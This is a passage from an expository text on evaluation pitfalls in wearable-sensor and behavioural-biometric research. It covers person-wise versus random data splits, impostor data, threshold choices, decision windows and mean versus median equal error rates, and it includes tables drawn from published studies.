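Dehghani and colleagues had first re-implemented an earlier study, using the same data and the same random cross-validation. Their nearest-neighbour scores agreed well with the published ones, but their two simpler models averaged 0.71 and 0.60, compared with about 0.91 and 0.88 in the original. Something other than the division of the data must have caused these gaps, but the researchers didn't investigate what.

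### Keeping whole recordings together

An intermediate option between splitting windows at random and separating people is to keep each continuous recording whole but allow recordings of the same person in both training and testing. Jordao, Nazare and colleagues (2018), in *Human Activity Recognition Based on Wearable Sensor Data*, re-implemented seven published methods and tested them on seven datasets with each kind of division. Some methods could not run on every dataset, so each average below covers only the methods that could run on that dataset. The second column gives the average number of recordings per person per activity.

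| Dataset | Recordings per person and activity | Random windows | Whole recordings | People kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 0.9 | 94.6% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| WISDM | 1.6 | 88.3% | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| MHEALTH | 2.2 | 90.0% | 83.4% | 84.5% |
| UTD-1 | 3.3 | 38.5% | 38.3% | 27.8% |
| UTD-2 | 4.2 | 75.9% | 75.4% | 68.6% |
| WHARF | 4.3 | 65.6% | 62.8% | 53.6% |
| USC-HAD | 4.7 | 85.4% | 83.1% | 72.1% |

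Accuracy was lower in every dataset when the researchers put different people in the training and test sets than when they split windows at random. In PAMAP2, it dropped as soon as they kept each recording entirely in one set, but in USC-HAD it hardly changed until they separated the people.

The number of recordings per person and activity, shown in the second column, probably explains this. PAMAP2 has about one recording of each person doing each activity, so moving that recording to the test set removes the model's only example of that person doing it. USC-HAD has nearly five, so if one is in the test set, the model can still learn from the others. Keeping whole recordings together can therefore be almost as strict as a person-wise split on one dataset and almost as lenient as a random split on another.

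The random windows in this comparison overlapped by half. When the windows didn't overlap but were still assigned at random, average accuracy fell by only 1.6 to 6.7 points. Removing the overlap therefore isn't enough, because neighbouring windows from the same recording are still very similar.

The way the data were divided also affected the ranking of the methods. On PAMAP2, a method by Kwapisz and colleagues ranked second of six, at 97.1%, when the researchers divided windows at random between training and testing. It ranked last, at 71.3%, when they tested on people whose data were not used in training.

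Random splits are common in health research. Saeb and colleagues reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, excluding those that built a separate model for each patient. Almost half had split the data without regard to which person they came from. The problem has persisted in newer fields. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a systematic review, identifies two studies that pooled every participant's observations before splitting them at random, and another that did not report whether it kept participants apart.

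### A smartwatch that may have recognised the walk

Even when a split keeps neighbouring samples apart, the model's task can be easier than the one the paper's title describes. In *Emotion-Recognition Using Smart Watch Sensor Data*, Quiroz, Geangu and Yong (2018) tried to tell from people's movements whether they were happy or sad. Volunteers put on a smartwatch and a heart-rate strap and walked along a 250-metre corridor and back. Some watched a happy or sad film clip just before walking, some listened to music just before, and others listened to music while they walked. Each person did one happy walk and one sad walk, with a neutral one in between.

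The researchers built a separate model for each of 44 people from one-second windows that overlapped by half. They first used ordinary cross-validation. Then they repeated the test with each fold holding out one unbroken stretch of a happy or sad walk, so that few test windows had a close neighbour in the training data. Finally, they trained on some people and tested on others. The last column of the table is for a different kind of model, which did at least as well as the original on new people.

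| Condition | Random windows | Unbroken stretches | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film clip, then walk | 85.4% | 65.1% | 51.5% |
| Music, then walk | 80.6% | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| Music while walking | 89.1% | 73.1% | 50.5% |

Testing on unbroken stretches instead of random windows lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 percentage points. The absence of neighbouring windows from the training data may not explain the whole drop. Each test stretch contained only one emotion, so the training data had slightly more of the other, which could push the model towards the wrong answer. A program that always chose the more common emotion in its training data scored close to 0% on this test, compared with about 50% on random windows.

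The test Quiroz and colleagues used doesn't support their conclusion that, for at least half of the people in two of the three conditions, the models were probably learning patterns associated with emotion. When they held out a stretch of the happy walk, the rest of that walk stayed in training, so the model could succeed by telling one walk from another. The most useful feature was heart rate, which can differ between two walks for many reasons besides mood. To rule this out, they would have needed a second happy walk and a second sad walk from each person, preferably on another day. On people it hadn't been trained on, the model did no better than guessing.

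### Whether to split by person every time

Saeb and colleagues argue that the split should imitate the way people will use the model. A model that will diagnose new patients should be tested on new patients. A model that will follow one patient over time should be tested on that patient's later recordings, which doesn't call for a person-wise split. A model that will be used at another hospital should be tested on hospitals left out of training, so a person-wise split alone isn't enough.

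*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains the views of the two reviewers of Saeb et al.'s paper and a reply from the original team. Both reviewers agreed that models can exploit a person's identity, but one doubted the paper's remedy.

Max Little's objection is based on the theory behind cross-validation, which assumes that training and test samples are independent and follow the same distribution. People differ, so each person's samples tend to form their own cluster. Removing one person from training removes that whole cluster, and the test data then no longer follow the same distribution as the training data. Little found this mismatch for every person in a clinical dataset, on the feature he tested. A model can't be expected to do well on a pattern missing from its training data, so a person-wise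 test may make it look worse than it is. Little suggests that this could explain the gap that Saeb and colleagues found just as well as leakage does.

He also questions whether a random split breaks the assumption that samples are independent. Samples can cluster by person without depending on one another, just as repeated throws of a loaded die are independent even though they favour one number. In his data, the average correlation between consecutive samples from the same person was only 0.06.

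This objection holds if the model will be used only on people who were in its training data, because their clusters will be in that data too and a person-wise split is then too harsh. But if the model will be used on new people, the mismatch that Little describes will also occur in use, so the test should include it.

A simulation by Saeb and colleagues supports the second half of this. They generated artificial patients and healthy people from the formula

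y = aβ + bu + cv + dε

where y is the value of one feature in one recording. The term β is +1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person, so a sets the strength of the disease's effect. The term u is a random offset that stays the same in all of one person's recordings, and v is a random offset that changes with every recording. The term ε belongs to the feature itself and is the same for everyone. Increasing b makes people differ more from each other, while increasing c makes each person less consistent.

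The researchers gave each simulated person 100 recordings with ten features and varied the number of people from 4 to 32. They trained models with both kinds of split, then measured the models' true error rate on ten more simulated people whom neither split had used. The person-wise estimate was close to the true error, and the random split's estimate was far too low. When there were few people, increasing b raised the person-wise error sharply but left the random split's error almost unchanged, because its training data already included nearly everyone's offset. The two estimates moved closer together as the number of people grew, since it is harder to recognise one person among 32 than among four.

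Little is right that this is a toy model built to show the flaw, but it also has the structure he describes. Once a simulated person's offset is fixed, their recordings are clustered and independent of one another. The random split still gave the wrong result for people who weren't in the training data.

Other parts of his criticism are more convincing. A person-wise split doesn't remove every misleading clue. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can pass the test by detecting age, and readers may trust the result more because the researchers used the recommended split. The other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, agrees that a diagnostic method for new patients needs a test on new patients, but points out that changing the split measures such a problem without fixing it. He describes a study that estimated people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the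 scanner, and movement affects the image, so the researchers also tested their model on a subset of people chosen to make age and movement unrelated.

Little suggests running both kinds of split and treating an unexpected difference between the results as a sign that the model may be using individuals' identities. Some later researchers have adopted this. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of survival in 24 minipigs with three blood samples from each, calls it current best practice, on the understanding that the random split overestimates performance and the split by animal underestimates it. For a model that will be used on new individuals, though, the person-wise result deserves more weight, because the simulation suggests that the true figure is likely to be much closer to it.

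### When the split makes little difference

Splitting data by person and splitting it at random can also give similar scores. Krishna, Sankar and Ghiasi (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity as a Unimodal Signal for Aerobic Exercise Detection*, used the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, to tell hard cycling from rest in 27 people. The best F1 score was 91% with both leave-one-subject-out and five random folds, though a different model achieved it in each case. The average across all twelve models was about 83% with leave-one-subject-out and 82% with random folds.

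The reason is that each person in the study supplied exactly one window of rest and one of exercise. These had opposite labels, so if a random split put one in training and the other in the test, recognising the person could not reveal the answer and might even suggest the wrong one. In the example of the four walkers, by contrast, every recording of a person had the same label, so recognising the person was enough to know the label. Before running anything, a re-implementer can check whether knowing who produced a sample would help to guess its label.

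Both skin-conductance results may still be too good. The researchers chose features using data from all 27 people before they split the data, so the people in each test had already influenced the model. They acknowledge this. Neither kind of split can prevent this form of leakage, because it happens before the split. Anything learned from the data has to come from the training part alone, even the average used to rescale a feature. Georgiev and colleagues followed this rule when they rescaled their swipe features.

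Comparisons that change only the split, on the same data, are much better evidence of its effect than comparisons between different studies. Vos, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable Machine Learning for Stress Monitoring from Wearable Devices*, reviewed work on stress detection and found no definite difference in accuracy between studies that used leave-one-subject-out and studies that used ordinary cross-validation. In their table, eight studies of the first kind average about 84%, and eight that used ten folds average about 87%. But these studies also differ in their volunteers, sensors and ways of causing stress, and the ten-fold results alone run from 64.5% to 98.3%, so a ten-point difference between the splits could easily go unnoticed.

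### How much data to train on

Researchers also choose what share of the data to use for training. A larger share usually produces a better model but leaves fewer samples to test it on, which makes the measured error rate less certain.

In the smartphone study by Saeb and colleagues, the person-wise error rate with all 30 people was 9% when the model trained on half of them and about 7% when it trained on 29. Dibya and colleagues found a larger effect with passwords. A simple method that compares typing times had an equal error rate (EER) of 23.98% when it learned each user's typing from one session and 15.59% when it learned from ten. If one team reported only that it "enrolled each user", a second team using this method on the same people could guess the wrong number of sessions and get an EER about eight points different.

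Leave-one-subject-out trains on as many people as possible, but each test covers only one person, and people vary widely. On PAMAP2, which has ten people, Jordao and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 71.3% for Kwapisz and colleagues' method, with a confidence interval from 52.1% to 90.5%. With intervals this wide, almost none of the differences between methods were statistically significant. Varoquaux recommends repeatedly splitting the data, with 10% to 20% held out for testing each time, instead of leaving out one sample or person at a time.

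As a different remedy, Jordao and colleagues ran leave-one-subject-out ten times, each time training on a different 80% of the available training samples, and calculated the confidence interval from the variation between runs. The intervals became narrow enough to rank the methods. However, the same people took part in every run, so the intervals measure only how much the result depends on the choice of training samples. A team repeating the study on new volunteers would need to know how much the result would change with ten other people.

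### The ratio of genuine to impostor samples

Some published scores also depend on the mix of samples in the test set. The false accept rate and false reject rate don't, because each concerns only one kind of sample, and so the EER doesn't either. *Precision* does. For a system that recognises people, precision is the share of accepted samples that are genuine:

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

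Here p is the share of test samples that are genuine. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of genuine samples that the system accepts. FPR, the false positive rate, is another name for the false accept rate. The numerator represents the genuine samples accepted, and the denominator represents all samples accepted.

Suppose a system accepts 95% of genuine samples and 5% of impostor samples. If half of 1,000 test samples are genuine, it accepts 475 genuine samples and 25 impostor samples, so its precision is 0.95. If only 50 of the 1,000 are genuine, the same system accepts an average of 47.5 genuine samples and 47.5 impostor samples, so its precision is 0.50.

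The F1 score combines precision with TPR and inherits the problem:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

Dibya and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They used data from 75 people to test a system that monitors users as they type freely. Comparing each person with the 74 others produced 74 impostor samples for every genuine one. They kept all the genuine samples and reduced the impostor samples to the same number.

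| Measure | 74 impostor samples per genuine one | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| False reject rate | 16.47% | 16.47% |
| Accuracy | 94.85% | 89.26% |
| Precision | 18.42% | 94.35% |
| F1 score | 30.18% | 88.61% |

Putting the two error rates into the formulas gives both precision figures and both F1 scores exactly, so the ratio explains the whole change. The number of volunteers determined the ratio. If the researchers had recruited 150 people and compared each with all the others, the F1 score would have fallen further even if the system had worked just as well.

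A test set with equal numbers of genuine and impostor samples, as Dibya and colleagues recommend, isn't necessarily more realistic. The value of p should match the share of genuine samples in actual use. Dibya and colleagues expect impostor attempts to far outnumber genuine ones, in which case a precision of 94.35% would badly mislead a buyer. On a phone that other people rarely handle, genuine samples would far outnumber impostor attempts.

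Accuracy has a different weakness because it depends on the ratio of impostor to genuine samples. With 74 impostor samples for every genuine one, a system that rejected everybody would be 98.7% accurate, higher than the 94.85% in the table.

The same arithmetic can expose a mistake in a published result. Dibya and colleagues report testing their password system on 131 impostor samples per genuine one. They say it accepted 88.26% of genuine samples and rejected 95.01% of impostor samples, and that its accuracy was 98.24%. But accuracy is a weighted average of the first two percentages, so it can't be higher than 95.01%, and with this ratio it comes to about 94.96%. A team that rebuilt the system perfectly would still get an accuracy more than three points below the published one.

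## Impostor data, thresholds and decision windows

After dividing the owner's swipes between training and testing, researchers must still choose whose swipes to use as impostor data, where to set the threshold, and how many swipes to combine for each decision. In the swipe study by Georgiev and colleagues, any one of these choices could change the equal error rate (EER) by 1.5 percentage points or more, with the same features and the same kind of model.

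### Impostors who also supplied training data

The other people in a study usually supply the "somebody else" examples for training and also act as the impostors in the test. If the same people do both, the model trains on examples from the people it will have to reject, whereas a real phone would not normally have any swipes from the person who steals it.

Georgiev and colleagues ran their test both with and without the impostors in the training data. Their standard set-up excludes them by using one half of the other users for training examples and the other half as attackers. In a study with 41 users, a model for one phone's owner would train on 100 of the owner's swipes and a total of 100 swipes from 20 other users, then be tested against the remaining 20.

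To include the impostors in training, they make the same split but work with one group at a time. They train on the owner's 100 swipes and five swipes from each of the 20 people in the group, then test on the remaining swipes from the owner and those 20 people. They repeat this with the other group. In both setups, 20 people supply the "somebody else" examples for training, so the main difference is whether those people are also the impostors in the test.

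With 40 users, including the impostors in the training data lowered the mean EER by 2.55 points. The effect ranged from 0.3 to 6.9 points depending on the number of users, and it was largest in small groups. Since the total number of impostor swipes in training stays the same, each impostor's share shrinks as the number of users grows. Georgiev and colleagues put that share at 10% with 11 users and under 1% with more than 101. Their split into two groups would double both figures, but the share would shrink in the same way.

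Adding users therefore lowers the EER when the impostors are kept out of training, as in the comparison of 40 and 400 users, but raises it when they are included, because the model then has less data on each impostor. If a small study included impostors in training, a team that copies its procedure with more users should expect a higher EER than the published one.

Georgiev and colleagues report that 80% of earlier swipe studies trained on data from the same impostors they tested against. Their table lists 20 studies that did and five that didn't, so the 80% excludes three unclear cases and two studies to which the question didn't apply.

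Typing on a phone shows the same effect. Buschek, De Luca and Alt (2015), in *Improving Accuracy, Applicability and Usability of Keystroke Biometrics on Mobile Touchscreen Devices*, had 28 people type six passwords 20 times each in three hand positions, then do it all again at least a week later. This gave 20,160 correct entries. Each person in turn played the owner while the others attacked. The researchers trained one set of models on the owner and everybody else, and another set on the owner and everybody except the current attacker. These are the EERs for typing with one thumb:

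| Model | Same session, attacker in training | Same session, attacker left out | Later session, attacker in training | Later session, attacker left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 9.71% | 9.96% | 19.35% | 19.58% |
| Nearest neighbour | 3.05% | 6.27% | 11.15% | 13.61% |
| Support vector machine | 3.43% | 5.38% | 9.09% | 10.87% |

Averaged over the three models, training on the attacker's data cut the EER by 20.7% to 25.1% within a session, depending on the hand position, and by 4.7% to 11.4% across sessions. In percentage points, the cuts were closer, at 1.4 to 1.9 within a session and 1.2 to 1.6 across sessions. The relative cut was smaller across sessions mainly because the EER was higher there to begin with.

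The choice can also change which method performs best. Within a session, the nearest-neighbour model did better than the support vector machine when both trained on the attacker's data, but worse when neither did. Nearest-neighbour models rely on individual training samples, so a few from the attacker help them a great deal. This kind of model also gained the most in the swipe study, at 3.96 points. Naive Bayes, which reduces the training data to summary statistics, gained almost nothing in the typing study.

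Buschek and colleagues have another objection to training password models on other people's typing. Those people must have typed the owner's password, so it is no longer secret. A model can instead learn only from the owner and reject anything unusual. The best of the three such models they tried had an EER of 17.00% for one-thumb typing in the later session. A paper on this dataset could therefore report 9.09%, 10.87% or 17.00%, but only the 17.00% would apply to a phone protected by a secret password.

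Eberz (2018), in *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, tested the same choice on mouse, eye and touch data. Training on the attacker's data cut the EER by 22% to 63%. The abstract of an earlier version of this work, *Evaluating Behavioral Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (2017), gives only the 63% figure. Eberz also found, unexpectedly, that the effect was bigger in larger datasets. The swipe study is better evidence for this because it varied the number of users within one dataset, while the datasets Eberz compared also differed in sensor, task and time span.

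Eberz instead trained a separate model for each pair of owner and attacker, leaving only that attacker out of the training data. This gives each model more people to learn from, but a study with 470 users would need 220,430 models. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this method partly because giving each pair its own threshold risks overfitting.

Training on the impostors' data is legitimate when the finished system will have that data. Eberz gives the example of a company that wants to catch employees using each other's computers and can enrol all of them. A paper about such a system only has to state that the impostors are enrolled. If the threat is a stranger with a stolen phone, training on the impostors' data is a fault, and a serious one in a small study. A manufacturer could still ship phones with anonymous typing samples from volunteers, as Buschek and colleagues suggest for common words,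 provided that the test uses different people as impostors.

### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

The usual EER calculation takes its threshold from the test scores, which a phone in everyday use doesn't have. Georgiev and colleagues measured how much this matters. In their standard set-up, the EER was 8.7% with thresholds taken from the test swipes and 10.2% with thresholds taken from the training swipes.

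A model usually separates its own training swipes better than new ones, so a threshold that balances the errors in training may not balance them on new swipes. The 10.2% is therefore an EER only in a loose sense, because the two error rates may differ on the test swipes. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018), a typing study, instead uses the *half total error rate*, the average of the false accept and false reject rates, which don't have to be equal.

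Georgiev and colleagues don't list setting the threshold on the test set as a pitfall, because there may be better ways to set it than from the training scores. That seems reasonable if the EER is used only to compare methods and all of them are treated the same way. But it is wrong to present such an EER as the error rate users would experience. Someone who rebuilds the method as a working system with a threshold fixed in advance could find a gap of 1.5 points from the published EER even if the code has no mistakes.

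### One threshold each, or one for everybody

Researchers can also either set a separate threshold for each user or use the same one for all. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each have their own model, which scores four genuine and four impostor swipes.

| Model | Genuine swipes | Impostor swipes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.36, 0.32 |
| Ben's | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

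A threshold of 0.70 perfectly separates Ana's swipes from the impostors', and a threshold of 0.30 does the same for Ben. Each has a per-user EER of 0%, so the mean is also 0%.

No shared threshold works for both users. At 0.70, the system rejects every swipe Ben makes. At 0.30, it accepts every impostor on Ana's phone. At 0.47, it accepts two of the eight impostor swipes and rejects two of the eight genuine ones, which gives an EER of 25%. The same sixteen scores give an EER of 0% when each user has a separate threshold.

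Papers use several names for the two versions of the EER. *Robust Keystroke Biometric Anomaly Detection* (2016) distinguishes a "subject EER" from a "global EER", and *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* (2023) calls the per-user version "adaptive". Many papers just use "EER".

The difference is large in real typing data. For *Web-Based Benchmark for Keystroke Dynamics Biometric Systems* (Giot, El-Abed and Rosenberger, 2012), students and colleagues typed a login and password of their own choice on a web page, and 48 people provided enough samples. *Keystroke Dynamics Authentication For Collaborative Systems* (2009) made the same comparison on different typing data. The largest test is in *Type2Branch* (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024), which built a neural network to recognise typists and tested it on 15,000 people using computer keyboards and 5,000 using phones.

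| Study | One threshold per user | One shared threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *Keystroke Dynamics Authentication For Collaborative Systems*, best method | 4.28% | 9.78% |
| Giot and colleagues, mean of 13 feature combinations | 13.15% | 18.45% |
| González and colleagues, computer keyboards | 0.77% | 3.33% |
| González and colleagues, phones | 1.03% | 3.61% |

For computer keyboards, using a shared threshold instead of per-user thresholds more than quadrupled Type2Branch's EER, to 3.33% (the abstract of *Type2Branch* gives 3.25%). That difference is large enough to reverse a comparison between papers. The next-best system in the same competition, VeriKVC, had an EER of 1.32% with per-user thresholds and 4.03% with a shared one. Type2Branch had the lower EER in both cases, but comparing VeriKVC's 1.32% with Type2Branch's 3.33% would suggest that VeriKVC was better.

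The type of threshold can also change how methods rank within a single study. Giot and colleagues tried 13 combinations of timing features. One combined how long people held each key with the time between key presses, for both the login and the password. It ranked second with per-user thresholds, at 9.4%, and ninth with a shared threshold, at 19.96%. Those features must have separated each user from the impostors quite well, but at a different score for each user.

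Part of the advantage of per-user thresholds can be luck. González and colleagues set each person's threshold from that person's 30 test scores, ten genuine and twenty impostor. With so few scores, a threshold may well separate them cleanly by chance, but it might do worse on the next 30. *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* points out that setting individual thresholds accurately takes many samples from each person. The 0.77% is therefore closer to a best case than to what a new user would get after typing a few sentences.

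Per-user thresholds are legitimate if the system can set them from enrolment data, using other people's samples in place of impostors'. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* also tests a compromise that combines each user's statistics with those of the whole population. A shared threshold is equally legitimate and easier to set up, but researchers should report which kind they used. Buschek and colleagues used a shared threshold and Georgiev and colleagues used per-user ones, so their EERs would not be comparable even if both had studied swipes.

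### Equal errors, or no missed impostors

A bank that wants almost no false accepts has to set a stricter threshold than the one that makes the two error rates equal, and it may then reject many genuine samples. González and colleagues' systems had EERs below 4% on computer keyboards and phones. With a shared threshold, the keyboard system rejected 0.51% of genuine samples when it could accept 10% of impostor samples, 11.96% when it could accept only 1%, and 44.17% when it could accept only 0.1%. On phones, the rejection rate at the 0.1% limit was 63.62%.

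Some designers go further and set the threshold just high enough to reject every impostor sample in the test. The result then depends on a single score, the highest from any impostor. In the earlier example with twelve swipes, a threshold of 0.75 rejected every impostor swipe, but it also rejected two of the six genuine ones. If one more impostor swipe had scored 0.85, the threshold would have had to be at least 0.85, and the system would have rejected four of the six genuine swipes.

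A study with more impostor attempts is more likely to include such a swipe. Two teams with the same method could therefore report very different false reject rates at "zero false accepts" just because one used more impostor attempts. This threshold is a sensible choice for a high-security system, but the paper should give the number of impostor attempts along with the false reject rate. The false reject rate is needed because a system that rejects everybody also has a false accept rate of 0%.

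### How many swipes go into one decision

The swipe results so far use a decision window of one swipe. When Georgiev and colleagues averaged scores over more swipes, the EER fell from 8.2% with one swipe to 5.9% with two and below 3% with twelve. The 8.9-point difference they found when they changed several other choices together does not include any effect of longer windows.

Averaging helps because a single swipe can be unusual for many reasons, such as a bump on the bus. If the random variation in each score has a standard deviation of σ and the scores vary independently, the average of w scores has a standard deviation of

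σ / √w

so four swipes would halve the variation. Consecutive swipes tend to resemble one another, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Averaging also does little for an owner who is holding the phone in the other hand all afternoon, or against an intruder who naturally swipes like the owner.

Waiting for more swipes before each decision gives an intruder more time to use the phone. Georgiev and colleagues estimate that twenty swipes took about 14 seconds in their tasks. At the same pace, the twelve swipes that brought the EER below 3% would take a little over 8 seconds. An intruder who stops to read between swipes would have the phone for much longer.

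The usual test also assumes that every swipe in a window comes from the same person, which isn't true just after someone grabs an unlocked phone. Suppose the window covers the last ten swipes, the owner's swipes all score 0.9, the intruder's all score 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. After k swipes by the intruder, the average is

(0.9 × (10 − k) + 0.2 × k) / 10 = 0.9 − 0.07k

After four swipes, the average is still 0.62, so the phone stays unlocked. It locks only on the fifth, when the average drops to 0.55. With a window of one swipe, it would have locked immediately.

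Georgiev and colleagues tested ten-swipe windows containing from zero to ten intruder swipes. They describe the system as "severely insecure" during the intruder's first few swipes. The low EER of a long window applies only once every swipe in the window is the intruder's.

Combining swipes is a good idea for many real systems, but it causes problems when researchers compare results from different windows or don't say which window they used. In the 30 earlier swipe studies, windows ranged from 1 to 30 swipes, and five studies gave no result for a single swipe. Eberz reviewed 25 systems that check a user continuously and found that six didn't report whether they combined samples, although combining them can easily cut error rates by a factor of ten.

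A team re-implementing a system has to know how it combines the swipes in a window, as well as the window's length. The system can average the swipes' features before the model scores them, average the scores afterwards, or decide on each swipe separately and take a majority vote.

"One sample" can also mean very different amounts of behaviour. González and colleagues count about 50 typed characters as one sample and average its comparisons with five enrolment samples into a single score. Their "single-sample" result therefore draws on much more behaviour than one swipe does, and an intruder could type a short message before the system made its first decision.

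Georgiev and colleagues recommend that every study report its single-swipe result, even if the proposed system uses a longer window. They also ask for how long swipes last and the time between them, so that readers can work out how long an impostor would have. Eberz discusses a more direct measure, the average number of actions an impostor completes before the system locks them out. Readers would also need to know how many impostors the system never catches, because an average doesn't show whether most impostors get a few extra swipes or a few can keep using the phone indefinitely.

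## Mean, median and what they hide about users

Researchers usually summarize the EERs of all users in one figure. The ten invented users have EERs of 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 18 and 40%. The mean is 8.0%, and the median is 3.0%, halfway between the middle values, 2% and 4%. If the researchers also leave out the two worst users, the median falls to 1.5%. One paper could therefore report 8.0% and another 1.5% for the same method and scores.

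### Why a few people account for most of the errors

The mean of users' EERs is usually higher than the median because the EERs are unevenly spread. Most people are distinctive enough for a reasonable model to get them nearly right, so many EERs are close to 0%, the lowest possible value. A few people behave inconsistently, or much like somebody else, and their EERs can approach 50%, which is no better than guessing. These people raise the mean a lot but barely affect the median.

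Eberz traces this observation to 1998 work on speaker recognition by Doddington and colleagues, who sorted people into sheep, goats, lambs and wolves. Sheep are easy to recognise, goats are often rejected as strangers, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating others.

Eberz's eye-movement data are an extreme case. Within one session, the average false reject rate was about 7%, but 93% of users had no false rejects. The whole average came from the remaining 7% of users, so the system must have rejected them almost every time, and no user had a rate close to the average.

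Errors in touchscreen data are spread more evenly across users. When Eberz analysed an older collection of swipes, only 5% of users had no false rejects, and the errors were small for nearly everyone. How much the choice between mean and median matters therefore depends partly on the behaviour a study measures.

### A median that lost its label

Those swipes came from *Touchalytics* (2012), one of the first studies of swiping as a way to recognise people. Its 41 participants read Wikipedia articles and looked for differences between pairs of pictures on Android phones. The researchers combined 11 strokes for each decision and reported these median EERs, which vary with the task and the kind of model:

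| Training and test strokes | Median EER |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random from all sessions | 0% |
| From different sessions on the same day | 2% to 3% |
| Recorded a week apart | 0% to 4% |

The box plots in the results section of *Touchalytics* show what the medians leave out by marking each outlying user separately. A few users reached error rates of 10% even in the easiest test. *Touchalytics* also reports that the many outliers after a week suggest serious difficulty for at least some people.

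The paper then stops using the word "median". Its discussion describes the result as "approximately a 0% to 4% chance" of rejecting the right user or accepting the wrong one, and its conclusion gives "equal error rates between 0% and 4%". But the chance of an error is the mean EER, not the median. If someone picks one of the ten invented users at random and tests one swipe, that chance is 8.0%. The median of 3.0% means only that half of the users have a lower error rate and half a higher one.

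Most later researchers used means. Eberz reviewed 25 continuous authentication systems and marked only *Touchalytics* as giving the minimum, maximum and median. Three of the others reused its recordings and gave only means. Georgiev and colleagues likewise describe the EER in swipe research as a measure of "average system performance".

Anyone who compares the "0% to 4%" in *Touchalytics* with the 8.4% in the swipe study by Georgiev and colleagues is therefore comparing a median with a mean. The two studies also use different decision windows, which probably matters more here. With a single stroke, the *Touchalytics* models had an EER of about 13%. On the same recordings, Eberz got an EER of 2.99% between sessions, which is close to the published medians, as one would expect if errors are spread fairly evenly across users.

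### One table with two winners

Lamb and colleagues reported both the mean and the median in their study of people logging in to a fictional bank with a swipe. They compared three models. The shrunk covariance model fits a bell-shaped distribution to each user's swipes and simplifies it because there are few examples. The Bayesian Gaussian also fits a bell-shaped distribution, but starts from what is typical of other users. The infinite mixture allows each user several ways of swiping. The attackers had either never seen the user swipe or had watched over the user's shoulder.

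| EER | Shrunk covariance | Bayesian Gaussian | Infinite mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, attacker had not watched | 5.07% | 4.54% | 4.99% |
| Median, attacker had not watched | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mean, attacker had watched | 16.06% | 16.10% | 15.70% |
| Median, attacker had watched | 9.55% | 5.96% | 9.27% |

Against attackers who had watched, the Bayesian Gaussian has the worst mean and by far the best median. Lamb and colleagues rank the infinite mixture best by mean, but say that the Bayesian Gaussian arguably has the best distribution of errors. They add that only a larger experiment could settle which model is best, and they are right to be cautious, because the means differ by just 0.4 points across 32 people.

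The median doesn't distinguish between the models at all when the attacker hadn't watched. A median of 0.00% for 32 people means that at least 17 had no errors. With shrunk covariance, the mean is 5.07%, so the other people, at most 15, must have an average EER of at least 10.8% (5.07 × 32 / 15).

Many of those zeros are based on little data. Some users had only ten genuine swipes left for testing after the model had trained on their first ten. Ten attempts without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that a user's false reject rate is below about 26%. Some of the users with no errors would probably have had some in a longer test.

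Against attackers who had watched, the Bayesian Gaussian had a median EER of 5.96% and a mean of 16.10%. Half of the users therefore had EERs of at most 5.96%, and the other half must have averaged at least 26%. A bank would need to know that before relying on this model, and it isn't obvious from the median or the mean alone.

### The case for each figure

Researchers who prefer the median want a figure that describes an ordinary user and doesn't depend on which unusual people happened to volunteer. Suppose a second team recruits nine people who match the first nine invented users, but its tenth has an EER of 5% instead of 40%. The mean falls from 8.0% to 4.5%, and the median stays at 3.0%. With so few users, the mean depends heavily on one person. An extreme value may also result from an accident in the experiment, such as a loose sensor, and have little to do with the method.

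*Beyond the Voice* (Ineza, Ullah and colleagues, 2025) uses the median for this reason. The team fitted a helmet with motion sensors around the mouth to help detect when a caller is using a cloned voice. The 43 participants talked with a researcher while sitting, walking or climbing stairs, then repeated this at least a day later. The team trained on one conversation and tested on the other. For their better model, a neural network that processes the motion as a sequence, the median EER was 1% or lower in every condition.

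Ineza and colleagues also warn that the median hides the people for whom the system fails. They found three such people, with EERs above 30%, among the 32 who did the seated test. Even if the other 29 had EERs of 0%, the mean would be at least 2.8% (3 × 30 / 32), nearly three times the median.

Both models that Ineza and colleagues tried failed on the same three people, so an unlucky training run is an unlikely cause. All three were non-native speakers of English, but the study had seventeen other non-native speakers, many with very low EERs. Ineza and colleagues suggest that pronunciation, speaking pace or the fit of the sensors might explain the failures. A badly fitting strap would be easy to fix, but a reader who saw only the median of 1% would have no reason to look for one.

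The mean reflects every user's errors, including those of people for whom the system works badly. It is the right figure for estimating how many errors to expect if a company gives the system to everybody, assuming they all use it equally often. A reader can also calculate the mean for two groups together from each group's mean and number of users, which is impossible with medians.

The weakness of the mean is that it can be the same for very different groups. If all ten invented users had an EER of 8%, the mean would still be 8.0%, but no user would have an EER of 40%, as one does now.

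The choice between mean and median can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival method gives each of the ten users an EER of 5%. Its mean is better than the original method's (5% against 8%), but its median is worse (5% against 3%). For a lock that everyone in a company has to use, the rival is better. A phone maker might reasonably prefer the original method if the two people it fails can use a PIN instead, because the median describes what most customers would get.

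### Showing more of the distribution

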